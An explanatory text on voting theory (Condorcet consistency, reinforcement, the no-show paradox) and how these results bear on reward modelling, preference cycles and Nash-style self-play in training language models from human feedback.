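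Rules other than supermajority rules also create vetoes. Blair and Pollak (1982) proved that when options outnumber members, any rule that never produces a cycle and satisfies Arrow's other conditions lets at least one member veto the group's preference on some minimum number of pairs. As the number of options grows, the share of pairs that some member can veto approaches 100%. Moulin also objects that groups using such rules are indecisive, because they leave too many options unbeaten.

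### Merging two electorates

A group that needs only a winner can follow its majorities when they agree on one and use some other method when they don't. But any such rule will sometimes violate a condition called reinforcement, which requires that if two separate electorates elect the same candidate, they also elect that candidate when they vote together. Population-consistency, one of the two axioms behind maximal lotteries, applies the same idea to lotteries.

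Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies reinforcement. Brandt, Dong and Peters give a short proof that needs only nine voters, in two groups:

| | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second group | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first group, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 2. The rule has to pick someone, so suppose it picks A. (If it picks B or C, we can relabel the candidates in the second group to match.) In the second group, A beats C by 2 to 1 and B by 3 to 0, so a Condorcet-consistent rule picks A there too. But among all nine voters, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so the rule must pick C.

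Moulin points out that this can happen only because of cycles. If A were the Condorcet winner in both groups, a majority of each group would prefer A to any given rival, and so would a majority of everyone. A defender of Condorcet's principle might therefore say that the first group never really agreed on A. Four of its six members preferred C to A, and A won only because the rule had to choose someone from the cycle.

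At a lecture in 2022, Moulin asked how few voters are enough for Young and Levenglick's theorem. Brandt, Dong and Peters found by computer that eight is the minimum, though five are enough if the rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. Young showed in 1975 that, when the number of potential voters is unlimited, scoring methods are the only rules that treat everyone alike, satisfy reinforcement, and let a tiny minority do no more than break ties.

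The conflict is about choosing winners. John Kemeny's rule chooses the full ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, and it puts the Condorcet winner first if there is one. According to *Applied Social Choice*, Young and Levenglick showed that this rule is consistent as a way of choosing rankings but not as a way of choosing winners. If two electorates have the same Kemeny ranking, they keep it when they merge. But if they agree on who comes first and disagree about the rest, the merged electorate can put someone else first.

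### Better off staying at home

Participation is the condition that no voter gets a worse result by voting honestly than by staying at home. In 1983, Fishburn and the political scientist Steven Brams found that single transferable vote, a common voting rule, can violate this condition, and they called such violations the no-show paradox. In *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (1988), Moulin proved that with four or more candidates and at least 25 potential voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner violates participation.

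The proof starts with 15 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, D, B, C |
| 3 | A, D, C, B |
| 5 | D, B, C, A |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |

Later, four more voters join, who all rank the candidates C, A, B, D. The margins before and after are:

| Pair | 15 voters | 19 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B by 3 | A by 1 |
| A and C | C by 3 | C by 7 |
| A and D | A by 5 | A by 9 |
| B and C | B by 9 | B by 5 |
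| B and D | D by 7 | D by 3 |
| C and D | D by 7 | D by 3 |

Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation and elects D when there are 15 voters. Four more people then arrive, one at a time, who each rank D first and A second. Each would get their favourite by not voting, so by participation D must still win after they vote. But their votes reduce A's lead over D from 5 to 1 and turn A's 3-vote losses to B and C into 1-vote wins. A is now the Condorcet winner, so the rule must elect A. This contradicts D's win, so the rule can't have elected D with the original 15 voters.

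The same argument rules out any candidate who loses to an opponent by more than that opponent loses to anyone. D beats B and C by 7 each and loses only to A, by 5. So the rule can't elect B or C either, and it must elect A.

Now the four voters who rank the candidates C, A, B, D join the original 15. They prefer only C to A, so by participation the winner must be A or C. But B beats C by 5 and loses to nobody by more than 3, which rules out C. And C beats A by 7 and loses to nobody by more than 5, which rules out A. So no rule can satisfy both conditions. Ruling out A takes six imaginary newcomers on top of the 19 voters, hence the figure of 25. The proof extends to more than four candidates by having every voter rank the extra ones last.

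Different rules fail at different points in this argument, but for each rule there is an election in which some voter would have done better not to vote.

### Twelve voters, or three candidates

Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the number of voters from 25 to 12. They wrote the two conditions as a logical formula, in which each variable represents the rule electing a particular candidate for a particular set of margins, and used a program to check whether all parts of the formula could be true together. They then extracted a small contradictory part and turned it into a proof that people can read. Their first search covered only rules that depend solely on the margins, but they used its results to choose which electorates to examine and found a proof for all rules.

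With four candidates and up to 11 voters, the program found a rule that satisfies both conditions. The rule is a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of margins. In 99.8% of these cases, it elects a maximin winner, a candidate whose worst pairwise result is at least as good as every other candidate's worst. But no rule that *always* elects a maximin winner satisfies participation for four candidates and seven voters. A committee of 11 could use the table to avoid the paradox, but it would have to look up the winner in a table too large to remember and hard to explain.

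If a rule allows ties and voters judge a set of tied candidates by the one they like best, the conflict begins at 17 voters instead of 12. If the rule chooses a lottery instead, the conflict again begins at 12 voters when voting must give each person a lottery at least as good as the one they would get by abstaining, on every utility function that fits their ranking. But some randomised rules satisfy both conditions if abstaining may lead to a lottery that the person can't compare with the one they get by voting.

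With three candidates, Moulin found that electing the maximin winner, with ties broken in a fixed order, satisfies participation. To see why, suppose that A is winning and one more person votes:

- If she ranks A first, A's worst margin improves by one vote. Nobody else's can improve by more, so A still wins.
- If she ranks A second, she could be worse off only if her last choice won. But her last choice loses a vote against both of the others, and A's worst margin falls by at most one, so her last choice can't overtake A.
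- If she ranks A last, she can't be worse off.

The second case fails with four candidates. If she ranks them B, A, C, D, her ballot adds a vote against A in its contest with B and a vote for C in its contest with D. If those contests were A's and C's worst results, C may overtake A even though she prefers A to C.

Brandt, Dong and Peters proved that with three candidates, a Condorcet-consistent rule picks only maximin winners if it satisfies participation and doubling the electorate never changes its result. Participation here again assumes that voters judge ties by the candidate they like best. The uncovered set and Copeland's rule can pick others, because they pick all three candidates from any cycle of three, whatever the sizes of its majorities. With three candidates, maximin is also the same as Condorcet's own proposal to ignore the smallest majority in a cycle, but it still violates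 reinforcement.

### Which cost is worse?

Scoring methods satisfy participation and reinforcement for any number of candidates, because points add up. If A has the most points in each of two electorates, A also has the most in total. A new voter gives A at least as many points as she gives any candidate she ranks below A, so her vote can't make one of them overtake A. But scoring methods can't guarantee that a candidate who beats every other by a majority will win.

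Neither family prevents voters from gaining by lying about their preferences. In *Strategyproofness and core stability*, Moulin asks whether any voting rule can ensure that voters never gain by lying. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that only a dictatorship does this if at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that there is little agreement about which voting method to use. The theorems leave room for disagreement, partly about how often each problem would occur. The no-show paradox can't happen if there is a Condorcet winner both with and without the voter in question. If her vote changes the winner from A to B, most voters preferred A to B without her but B to A with her, so she must prefer B. Both paradoxes therefore require an electorate without a Condorcet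 winner, which seems to be uncommon in practice. Scoring methods, by contrast, can reject a Condorcet winner even when the majority's preferences are transitive, as in the example with 11 voters.

But the rarity of the no-show paradox won't satisfy someone who thinks a ballot should never count against the person who cast it. Under a scoring method, the six voters who preferred A to B were outscored by ballots counted in the same way as theirs, whereas a voter in the no-show paradox gets a worse result by voting honestly than she would have by staying home.

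## What is lost when comparisons are turned into one score?

Most developers of language models in effect use a scoring method. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a single number, its reward, and then train the language model to write responses with high rewards. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The raters are like voters and the responses like candidates, and the reward model has to combine the raters' preferences even if the majorities form a cycle.

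### Fitting the scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response x a score r(x). The chance that a rater prefers x to y depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 2 means 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to fit the scores, which is to choose those that make the raters' answers most probable. This is the same as minimising the loss

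L = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))),

where the sum covers every comparison in the data.

Suppose that we can give each response any score. If n(x, y) is the number of times raters compared x with y, and p(x, y) is the share of those comparisons that x won, then the loss is lowest when, for every x,

Σ n(x, y) × [p(x, y) − P(x over y)] = 0,

where the sum covers all the other responses y. In other words, the number of comparisons that x won must equal the number that the model predicts. The model doesn't have to be right about any particular pair, because errors in x's favour can cancel errors against it.

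If raters compare every pair equally often, the scores rank responses by their average win rate. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its predicted total number of wins is higher, and that predicted total must equal the actual one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Borda's method would give the same order.

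In the symmetric cycle formed by Condorcet's three voters, each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three average one half and get equal scores. They would also get equal scores if every rater found them equally good. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), randomness in training would probably give one option a slightly higher reward in practice, and the language model would then learn to favour it.

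When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, ranking by score can contradict more of them than necessary. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. The win rates add up to 1.3 for a, 1.0 for c and 0.7 for b, so the scores rank them a, c, b. This order contradicts two of the three majorities, while the order a, b, c would contradict only one.

### When the majority's favourite comes second

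The scores can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose 51% of raters rank three responses a, b, c and the other 49% rank them b, c, a. Then a is the Condorcet winner, with 51% against each rival. But if raters compare all pairs equally often, a's win rates add up to 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02, b's to 0.49 + 1 = 1.49 and c's to 0.49. Solving the equations puts b 0.71 above a, and a 0.80 above c:

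| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 51% | 33% |
| a over c | 51% | 69% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for a add up to 1.02, as they must, but the model wrongly predicts that most raters prefer b to a. A language model trained to maximise this reward would write b.

The result depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they never compare b with c, the scores can match the remaining data exactly, and a comes first by a narrow margin. Let w be the number of comparisons of b with c divided by the number for each of the other two pairs. To find the value of w at which the order changes, suppose that a and b have equal scores. The equation for a is then (0.51 − 0.5) + (0.51 − q) = 0, where q is the predicted chance that a beats c, so q is 0.52. Since b has the same score as a, its equation is (0.49 − 0.5) + w(1 − 0.52) = 0,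 which gives w = 1/48. If raters compare b with c more than 1/48 as often as they compare each of the other pairs, b comes first.

Developers often compare responses that a language model has written. If they draw the two responses in each pair independently, b comes first whenever c makes up more than 2% of the model's output. Whether a or b gets the higher reward can therefore depend on how often the model writes c, which every rater likes less than b.

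Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that raters may have a reason to lie, as voters do under Borda's method. If the 51% pretended to prefer c to b, the totals would be 1.02 for a, 1.00 for c and 0.98 for b, and their favourite, a, would win.

### Raters who differ in unseen ways

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared set of scores. But raters may disagree because of something that isn't in the reward model's input, such as their income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context and imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, a US scheme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of the students come from richer families and lose 1 unit of utility each because the mention is a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 ×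 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But most raters prefer the response without it, so the reward model gives that response the higher score.

Majority rule would do the same here, so the problem isn't specific to scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. The fitted scores give the right order if the differences between raters amount to random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option.

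They also tested reward models on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so for 52.4%, and one trained on both did so for 25.1%. When they trained on both but estimated a range of possible scores for each response and judged it by the low end, the rate fell to 13.4% for one version of the method.

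In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility can be lost when comparisons are turned into a single score. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). A higher β means users more reliably pick the response with higher utility for them. A method's distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest.

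If training can change the language model without limit, a single score has a distortion between roughly β and a constant times β². Maximal lotteries have a distortion of roughly β/2, and no method can guarantee a lower one if each user makes only one comparison. For β = 5, this lower bound is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only about 40% of the possible average utility.

The gap is much larger if training has to keep the language model close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require. The worst-case distortion of a single score then grows exponentially with β, and it has no limit for a given β if the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other. A version of maximal lotteries still keeps the distortion to roughly β/2. These worst-case results don't measure how much real users lose.

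### Overruling everyone

A reward model that can give each response any score never contradicts a preference that all raters share, if each rater has a transitive ranking and all pairs are compared equally often. A response that everyone prefers to another does at least as well against every third response, so its average win rate is higher. But a practical reward model also has to score responses that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from features of the text.

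In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) consider rewards that are a weighted sum of such features. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with many other convex losses, can violate Pareto optimality, so that one response gets a lower reward than another even though everyone prefers the first. It can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rewards to match the majority on every pair if some choice of weights can.

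We can illustrate their example with two features, length and clarity, both measured relative to response c:

| | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the raters value length and clarity equally, so they rank the responses a, b, c. The other third care only about brevity and rank them c, b, a. Every pair therefore has the same two-to-one split, and the best-fitting scores place b exactly halfway between a and c. A weighted sum of length and clarity can do this only by putting all its weight on length.

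We now add a near-copy of each response, including a copy of c that is 0.01 shorter and 0.02 clearer. Everyone prefers this copy to c, the first group because it is clearer and the second because it is shorter. But each response differs so little from its near-copy that comparing the two barely changes the weights. The reward model still depends almost entirely on length, so it gives the shorter copy a lower reward than c.

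Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a budget. Disagreement between raters limits how large the weights can grow, and the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences have the most influence on the weights. More flexible reward models can fail too. They show that polynomials of any fixed degree can violate both conditions, and that small neural networks can violate Pareto optimality. Better data can help. If the compared responses differ equally often in every direction, and always by the same amount, a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences under some further assumptions, but it can still contradict the majority.

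These proofs rely on carefully placed responses, but violations also occur in real data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) introduces a method that directly penalises a weighted sum when it contradicts unanimous or majority preferences. On a dataset that records each rater's answers separately, the method produced 16% fewer violations than the Bradley-Terry fit. Most of the violations remained, which suggests that the restriction to weighted sums may matter more than the choice of loss.

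### How likely are cycles?

A score can match every majority preference unless those preferences form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, for three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle.

A majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Suppose three raters each rank the responses at random. Their rankings of any three responses can combine in 216 equally likely ways, 12 of which give a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Split n responses into n/3 separate groups of three, and the chance that no group has a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 44% with 30 responses and 94% with 150. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance also approaches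 100% exponentially fast as responses are added when there are more than three raters, and when some responses tend to rank higher than others.

But this is a strict test of a score. In the random example, only about 6% of triples are cyclic, however many responses there are, so a score might still match most majorities.

Real raters also agree more than random ones. In *TASTE* (2026), by Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, professional designers compared images from four AI models, in panels of five. They judged nine criteria, such as typography and colour, using 80 prompts for each. Zhu and colleagues then checked how often the panel's majority preferences among the four images contained a cycle, and drew samples of the same size from three older datasets:

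| Data | Share with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Designers, depending on the criterion | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| Kinds of sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Photo-style AI images | 6.0% |
| Five random rankings | 21.1% |

### Noise, disagreement or cyclic raters?

A cycle in pooled comparisons can have three quite different causes:

- **Noise.** Three responses are nearly equal in quality, and raters' mistakes happen to form a cycle. If the raters share one underlying ranking, such cycles disappear as they answer more often.
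- **Disagreement.** Each rater has a transitive ranking, but the majorities form a cycle, as with Condorcet's voters. More answers from the same population only make this cycle clearer.
- **Cyclic raters.** Individuals themselves have cyclic preferences, as many of the Warwick students did with some lotteries.

Anonymous data can't distinguish the last two. If every rater had the same cyclic preferences and gave the wrong answer a third of the time, each majority would be two thirds, as with Condorcet's voters. To tell them apart, researchers need to know who gave each answer and ask the same person more than once.

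Zhu and colleagues did record who gave each answer and found no cycles within any designer's answers. The absence of cycles is weaker evidence than it seems, because the designers kept comparing images until their ranking was settled.

They also conclude that the designers shared a weak common ranking rather than belonging to factions with different tastes, because factions would raise the share of cycles above 21.1%. But two factions need not produce any cycles. If three designers had one ranking and two had another, the majority would always follow the first ranking. The raters in the 51/49 example also form two factions, and their majorities are transitive. A low rate of cycles therefore doesn't show that one score represents everyone well.

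### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models, which can also give cyclic answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two models to compare responses from sets of three other models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were nontransitive for 4.0% to 8.5% of the prompts, most often when the three models were similarly good. The figure for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. Newer models may be more consistent.

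Some of the nontransitivity may arise because a judge favours whichever response comes first. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which reduced the nontransitivity but did not remove it. A model may also switch between several rankings, in which case the cycles would come from conflicts between those rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a mixture of rankings predicts models' choices better than a single one.

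Some much higher figures measure something else. In *ELSPR* (2025), Yu, Liu and colleagues found that 68% of the responses judged by the model Qwen2.5-Max were part of a nontransitive group. They counted every response in a loop of any length, including loops with ties, and recorded a tie whenever the judge's answer changed with the order of the responses. A single upset can make this measure very large. When player 10's win over player 1 is the only upset among the ten chess players, all ten are in one loop, but only 8 of the 120 groups of three are cyclic.

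A judge can give few cyclic answers and still be unreliable. A model that picked a new random ranking for each run would never give cyclic answers within a run, but its rankings would be useless. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, therefore measured both consistency within a run and agreement between runs. They asked three models to prioritise emergency patients and people who needed housing. Llama's answers were the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed the least between runs.

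### The case for one score

Learning one score per response takes far less data than learning a separate number for each pair. With 100 responses, there are 4,950 pairs but only 99 independent differences between scores. If raters have compared a with b and b with c, the scores also predict how a would do against c. A model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer can represent cycles. However, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) says that such models need a lot of data to learn transitivity where it does hold.

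Pooling comparisons can also cancel out many of a judge's inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo gave some cyclic answers on individual prompts, but they found no cycles among the models it judged after averaging over all the prompts. They then compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores. The resulting ranking had a 96.4% correlation with one based on human votes, compared with 95.0% when they measured each model only against a fixed opponent. Some of this improvement may come from using more opponents rather than from the scores.

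*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) defends the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly cyclic. Its developers correct or give less weight to comparisons that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This makes sense for mistakes and near ties, but it can remove evidence that groups of raters really disagree.

When raters disagree, Borda's objection to electing the majority's favourite also applies here. In the 51/49 example, 49% of raters put a last and nobody puts b last. If a first place is worth 1 to each rater, a second place 0.5 and a last place 0, b averages 0.745 and a averages 0.51. If all pairs are compared equally often and each response can have any score, the fitted ranking also satisfies participation and reinforcement, which rules that always follow the majority can't guarantee. Uneven sampling and restricted reward models can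 undo these advantages.

Representing cycles doesn't always lead to better results, either. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained language models with Bradley-Terry rewards and with a pairwise model that allows cycles. In four comparisons using existing training methods, the win rate against a reference model was 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points higher with the pairwise model. But the pairwise model also led to longer responses, which judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, the Bradley-Terry rewards did better in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The pairwise model did better after the correction only with a new training method that Umer and colleagues designed for it.

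## How can a learner aim for behaviour that no rival beats?

A learner that doesn't reduce comparisons to scores has no highest score to aim for, so it needs another goal. One candidate is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. A policy here is a rule for choosing responses, possibly at random, and it wins when a randomly chosen rater prefers its response to the rival's. Write P(x over y) for the share of raters who prefer response x to response y, and π(x) for the probability that policy π gives x. The chance that π beats a rival policy ρ is then

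P(π over ρ) = Σ π(x) ρ(y) P(x over y),

where the sum covers every pair of responses. The goal is a policy π for which this is at least ½ for every ρ.

A policy that no rival beats is a maximal lottery over responses, where the preference margins are P(x over y) − ½. The minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. In the 51/49 example, the policy always gives a, even though Bradley-Terry scores can rank b first.

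In the cycle where 90% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a, the fitted scores rank a first. The unbeaten policy instead gives a and b with probability 1/6 each and c with probability 2/3, and it wins half the time against each response.

### From search engines to language models

This goal entered machine learning through the dueling bandits problem, which Yisong Yue and colleagues posed in 2009. A learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which one wins. For example, a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and record which method's results the user clicks.

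Most early work on the problem assumed that one action, the Condorcet winner, beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, tested this assumption with simulated users and ranking methods drawn from a set of 136. The more methods they compared at once, the less often there was a Condorcet winner. They proposed aiming instead for a von Neumann winner, a random mixture of actions that no action beats. They also let the choice depend on context, such as information about the user. The mixture is then over whole policies, and the guarantee that no policy beats it covers only the class of policies that the learner considers, such as all decision trees of a certain kind.

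To find a von Neumann winner, they ran two copies of a learning algorithm against each other. In each round, each copy chose an action, and the winner got a reward of 1 and the loser −1. The average of one copy's choices over many rounds is close to a von Neumann winner, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to set two policies against each other in reinforcement learning from preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues then applied the idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The title refers to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by switching. In this game, two players who both use the unbeaten policy are in equilibrium.

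### Learning by self-play

One learner is enough. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, who trace the goal back to Kreweras and Fishburn, point out that the game looks the same from both sides. Two copies that start out identical would make identical updates, so the learner can simply play against itself:

1. Draw several responses from the current policy.
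2. Ask raters, or a model trained to predict their preferences, to compare them.
3. Use each response's share of wins as its reward.
4. Raise the probability of responses with high rewards, and repeat with the new policy as the opponent.

In the simplest version, the new probability of response y is proportional to

π(y) × exp(η × P(y over π)),

where P(y over π) is the win rate of y against the current policy and η sets the size of the steps. Take the cycle above and choose η so that a response's weight doubles for every ten percentage points of win rate. If the policy starts by giving each response equally often, the first three updates are as follows:

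| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Win rate against it | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Policy after one update | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Win rate against it | 53% | 30% | 54% |
| Policy after two updates | 62% | 3% | 34% |
| Win rate against it | 48% | 28% | 56% |
| Policy after three updates | 51% | 1% | 49% |

The first update favours a, as Borda's method would, because it uses average win rates against a fixed set of responses. Once the policy writes mostly a, the response that beats a starts to gain. A reward model trained once on the original comparisons would keep favouring a. But if developers keep retraining it on comparisons of the latest responses, its scores change much as these win rates do. Swamy and colleagues therefore think ordinary reward-based training may approximate self-play if the updates are frequent enough.

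### Why the average settles while the policy circles

After the third update, c's share keeps growing until c dominates. Then b recovers because it beats c, and a recovers next because it beats b. If the steps are tiny, the policy repeats the same cycle forever, with c's share moving between 33% and 91%. With steps as large as those in the table, the swings get wider.

The average over the whole loop is nevertheless the unbeaten policy, with c at 67%. This is because updates of this kind, with suitably small steps, do almost as well over time as the best single response would have done against the same opponents. The opponent is always the current policy, which wins exactly half the time against itself, so no single response can have won much more than half the time across all the past policies. Facing a past policy picked at random is the same as facing their average, so no response beats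 the average by much.

Swamy and colleagues saw this with a simulated four-legged robot. They defined preferences so that any finishing position lost to positions slightly further round a circle. During training, the robot's finishing position kept moving round the circle and on average covered all of it, as the unbeaten policy should.

To use the average of many language models, a developer would have to store every version and pick one at random for each answer. Developers usually keep a single version instead. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm returns the version that did best on validation data. If preferences are cyclic, that version may be far from the average, and some rival may beat it easily.

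Munos and colleagues make the latest policy converge by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the language model before this stage of training. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first moves the current policy part of the way back towards μ, and then raises the probability of responses that do well against this mixture. If τ is the strength of the penalty, they prove that after T updates the distance from the solution, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most

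8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

The penalty also changes the solution. In the cycle above, with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response equally often, the algorithm converges to 39% a, 13% b and 48% c. A rival that always gives c beats this policy 52.6% of the time. A smaller τ brings the solution closer to the unbeaten policy but slows convergence, because halving τ quadruples the bound.

A learner can also leave the language model unchanged and solve the game separately for each prompt. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sample N responses, compare every pair with a preference model, compute the unbeaten lottery over the N responses and draw the answer from it. On a summarisation dataset, this won about as often as a fine-tuned model. They prove that the result is close to unbeaten if the preference model's error is small compared with the probability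 of the rarest possible response. Almost any particular long response is extremely improbable, so the guarantee is of little use for long texts.

### Turning responses into vectors

Self-play needs a preference for every pair of responses, and comparing them one pair at a time is slow. A bilinear preference model instead turns each response into a vector and calculates the preference between two responses from their vectors. In the simplest case, response x becomes two numbers, u and v, and the score of x against y is

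s(x, y) = v(x)u(y) − u(x)v(y).

Swapping x and y changes the sign of the score s. We can also write s as the product of the first vector, a skew-symmetric matrix and the second vector. This is Fishburn's form, with learned features of a response in place of a lottery's probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula converts s into the chance that raters prefer x, but s need not be a difference between separate scores for x and y.

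We can picture each response as an arrow of length 1 on a dial. The score between two responses is the sine of the angle between their arrows. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each response beats the next with a score of 0.87, or a 70% chance of winning. If all the arrows point in nearly the same direction, the sine is close to the angle, and the model behaves like Bradley-Terry. More complicated preferences need vectors made of several pairs of coordinates, and the model adds up the scores from each pair. With enough pairs, the scores can match any margins between finitely many responses. The model still computes only one vector per response, not a separate number for every pair of responses.

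Unlike in Fishburn's theory, the solution here depends on whether the learner averages scores or chances of winning, because the formula that converts one into the other is nonlinear. In the cycle above, the preferences of 90%, 60% and 60% correspond to scores of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The maximal lottery for these scores gives c a probability of 73% instead of 67%.

### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

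Umer and colleagues used vectors of six numbers, or three pairs. They hoped that each pair would capture a different aspect of quality, such as helpfulness or accuracy. For each prompt, their method does the following:

1. The language model writes eight responses, and a fixed preference model turns each into a vector.
2. For each of the three pairs of numbers, the method averages every response's score against the other seven.
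3. It rescales these averages so that they vary equally for each pair of numbers, and adds them up.
4. It makes responses with high totals more probable.

The rescaling stops one aspect, such as length, from dominating the total. A monitor also checks whether the responses have started to differ mainly in one aspect. If so, it reduces that aspect's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original model. Umer and colleagues do not prove that this process leads to an unbeaten policy.

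They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the trained model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses against its own. After a correction for length, their model won 56.5% of the comparisons, while a model they trained online in the same way but with Bradley-Terry rewards won 41.9%. Their model also did better on three other benchmarks, though sometimes only slightly, as on WildBench, where it scored 38.0 out of 100, compared with 35.4.

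### What theory guarantees for bilinear preferences

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works out how fast a learner can improve in a more general version of the model. Each response has d known features, and the learner must estimate the skew-symmetric matrix that determines the preferences. After every comparison, it updates its estimate and solves the game as if the estimate were correct. The next comparison is between a response from that solution and one from a separate policy that explores.

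They measure how far the learner's policy falls short of winning half the time against its toughest rival, with a penalty that keeps policies close to a reference or spread out. They prove that this shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the error in the matrix, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. The total shortfall over T comparisons therefore grows no faster than (log T)², and the average shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. Earlier results of this kind required the penalty to be a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but this one holds for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

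The theorem's conditions are demanding. The features must be known in advance, whereas a preference model for text has to learn them. The exploring policy must produce responses that vary in every feature direction, and the learner must solve the game exactly each time. The bound also contains a factor of at least d⁵. With d = 100 features, this is 10 billion, so the theorem guarantees little until the learner has seen roughly that many comparisons.

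### Where do the gains come from?

Swamy and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that self-play handles cycles. They combined three groups, each with transitive preferences over three options, so that the overall preferences formed a cycle. Self-play learned the unbeaten mixture almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually ended up choosing a single option. On simulated control tasks with a true reward, self-play learned at least as fast as reward-based training. But when they randomly reversed some of the answers, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks because it had no reward model to average out the errors. None of these experiments involved language models.

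Munos and colleagues trained language models on summaries of online posts, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Plain self-play won 48.9% of comparisons against a model trained with a reward model. Six versions of Nash-MD, which differed in how much of the reference policy they mixed into the opponent, won between 28.4% and 59.8%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) quotes the 59.8%, but this was the best of the six results, and Munos and colleagues say they did not mean their experiments to show that one method is superior. The two approaches also got their feedback from different trained models, so a difference in the quality of those models could explain the result.

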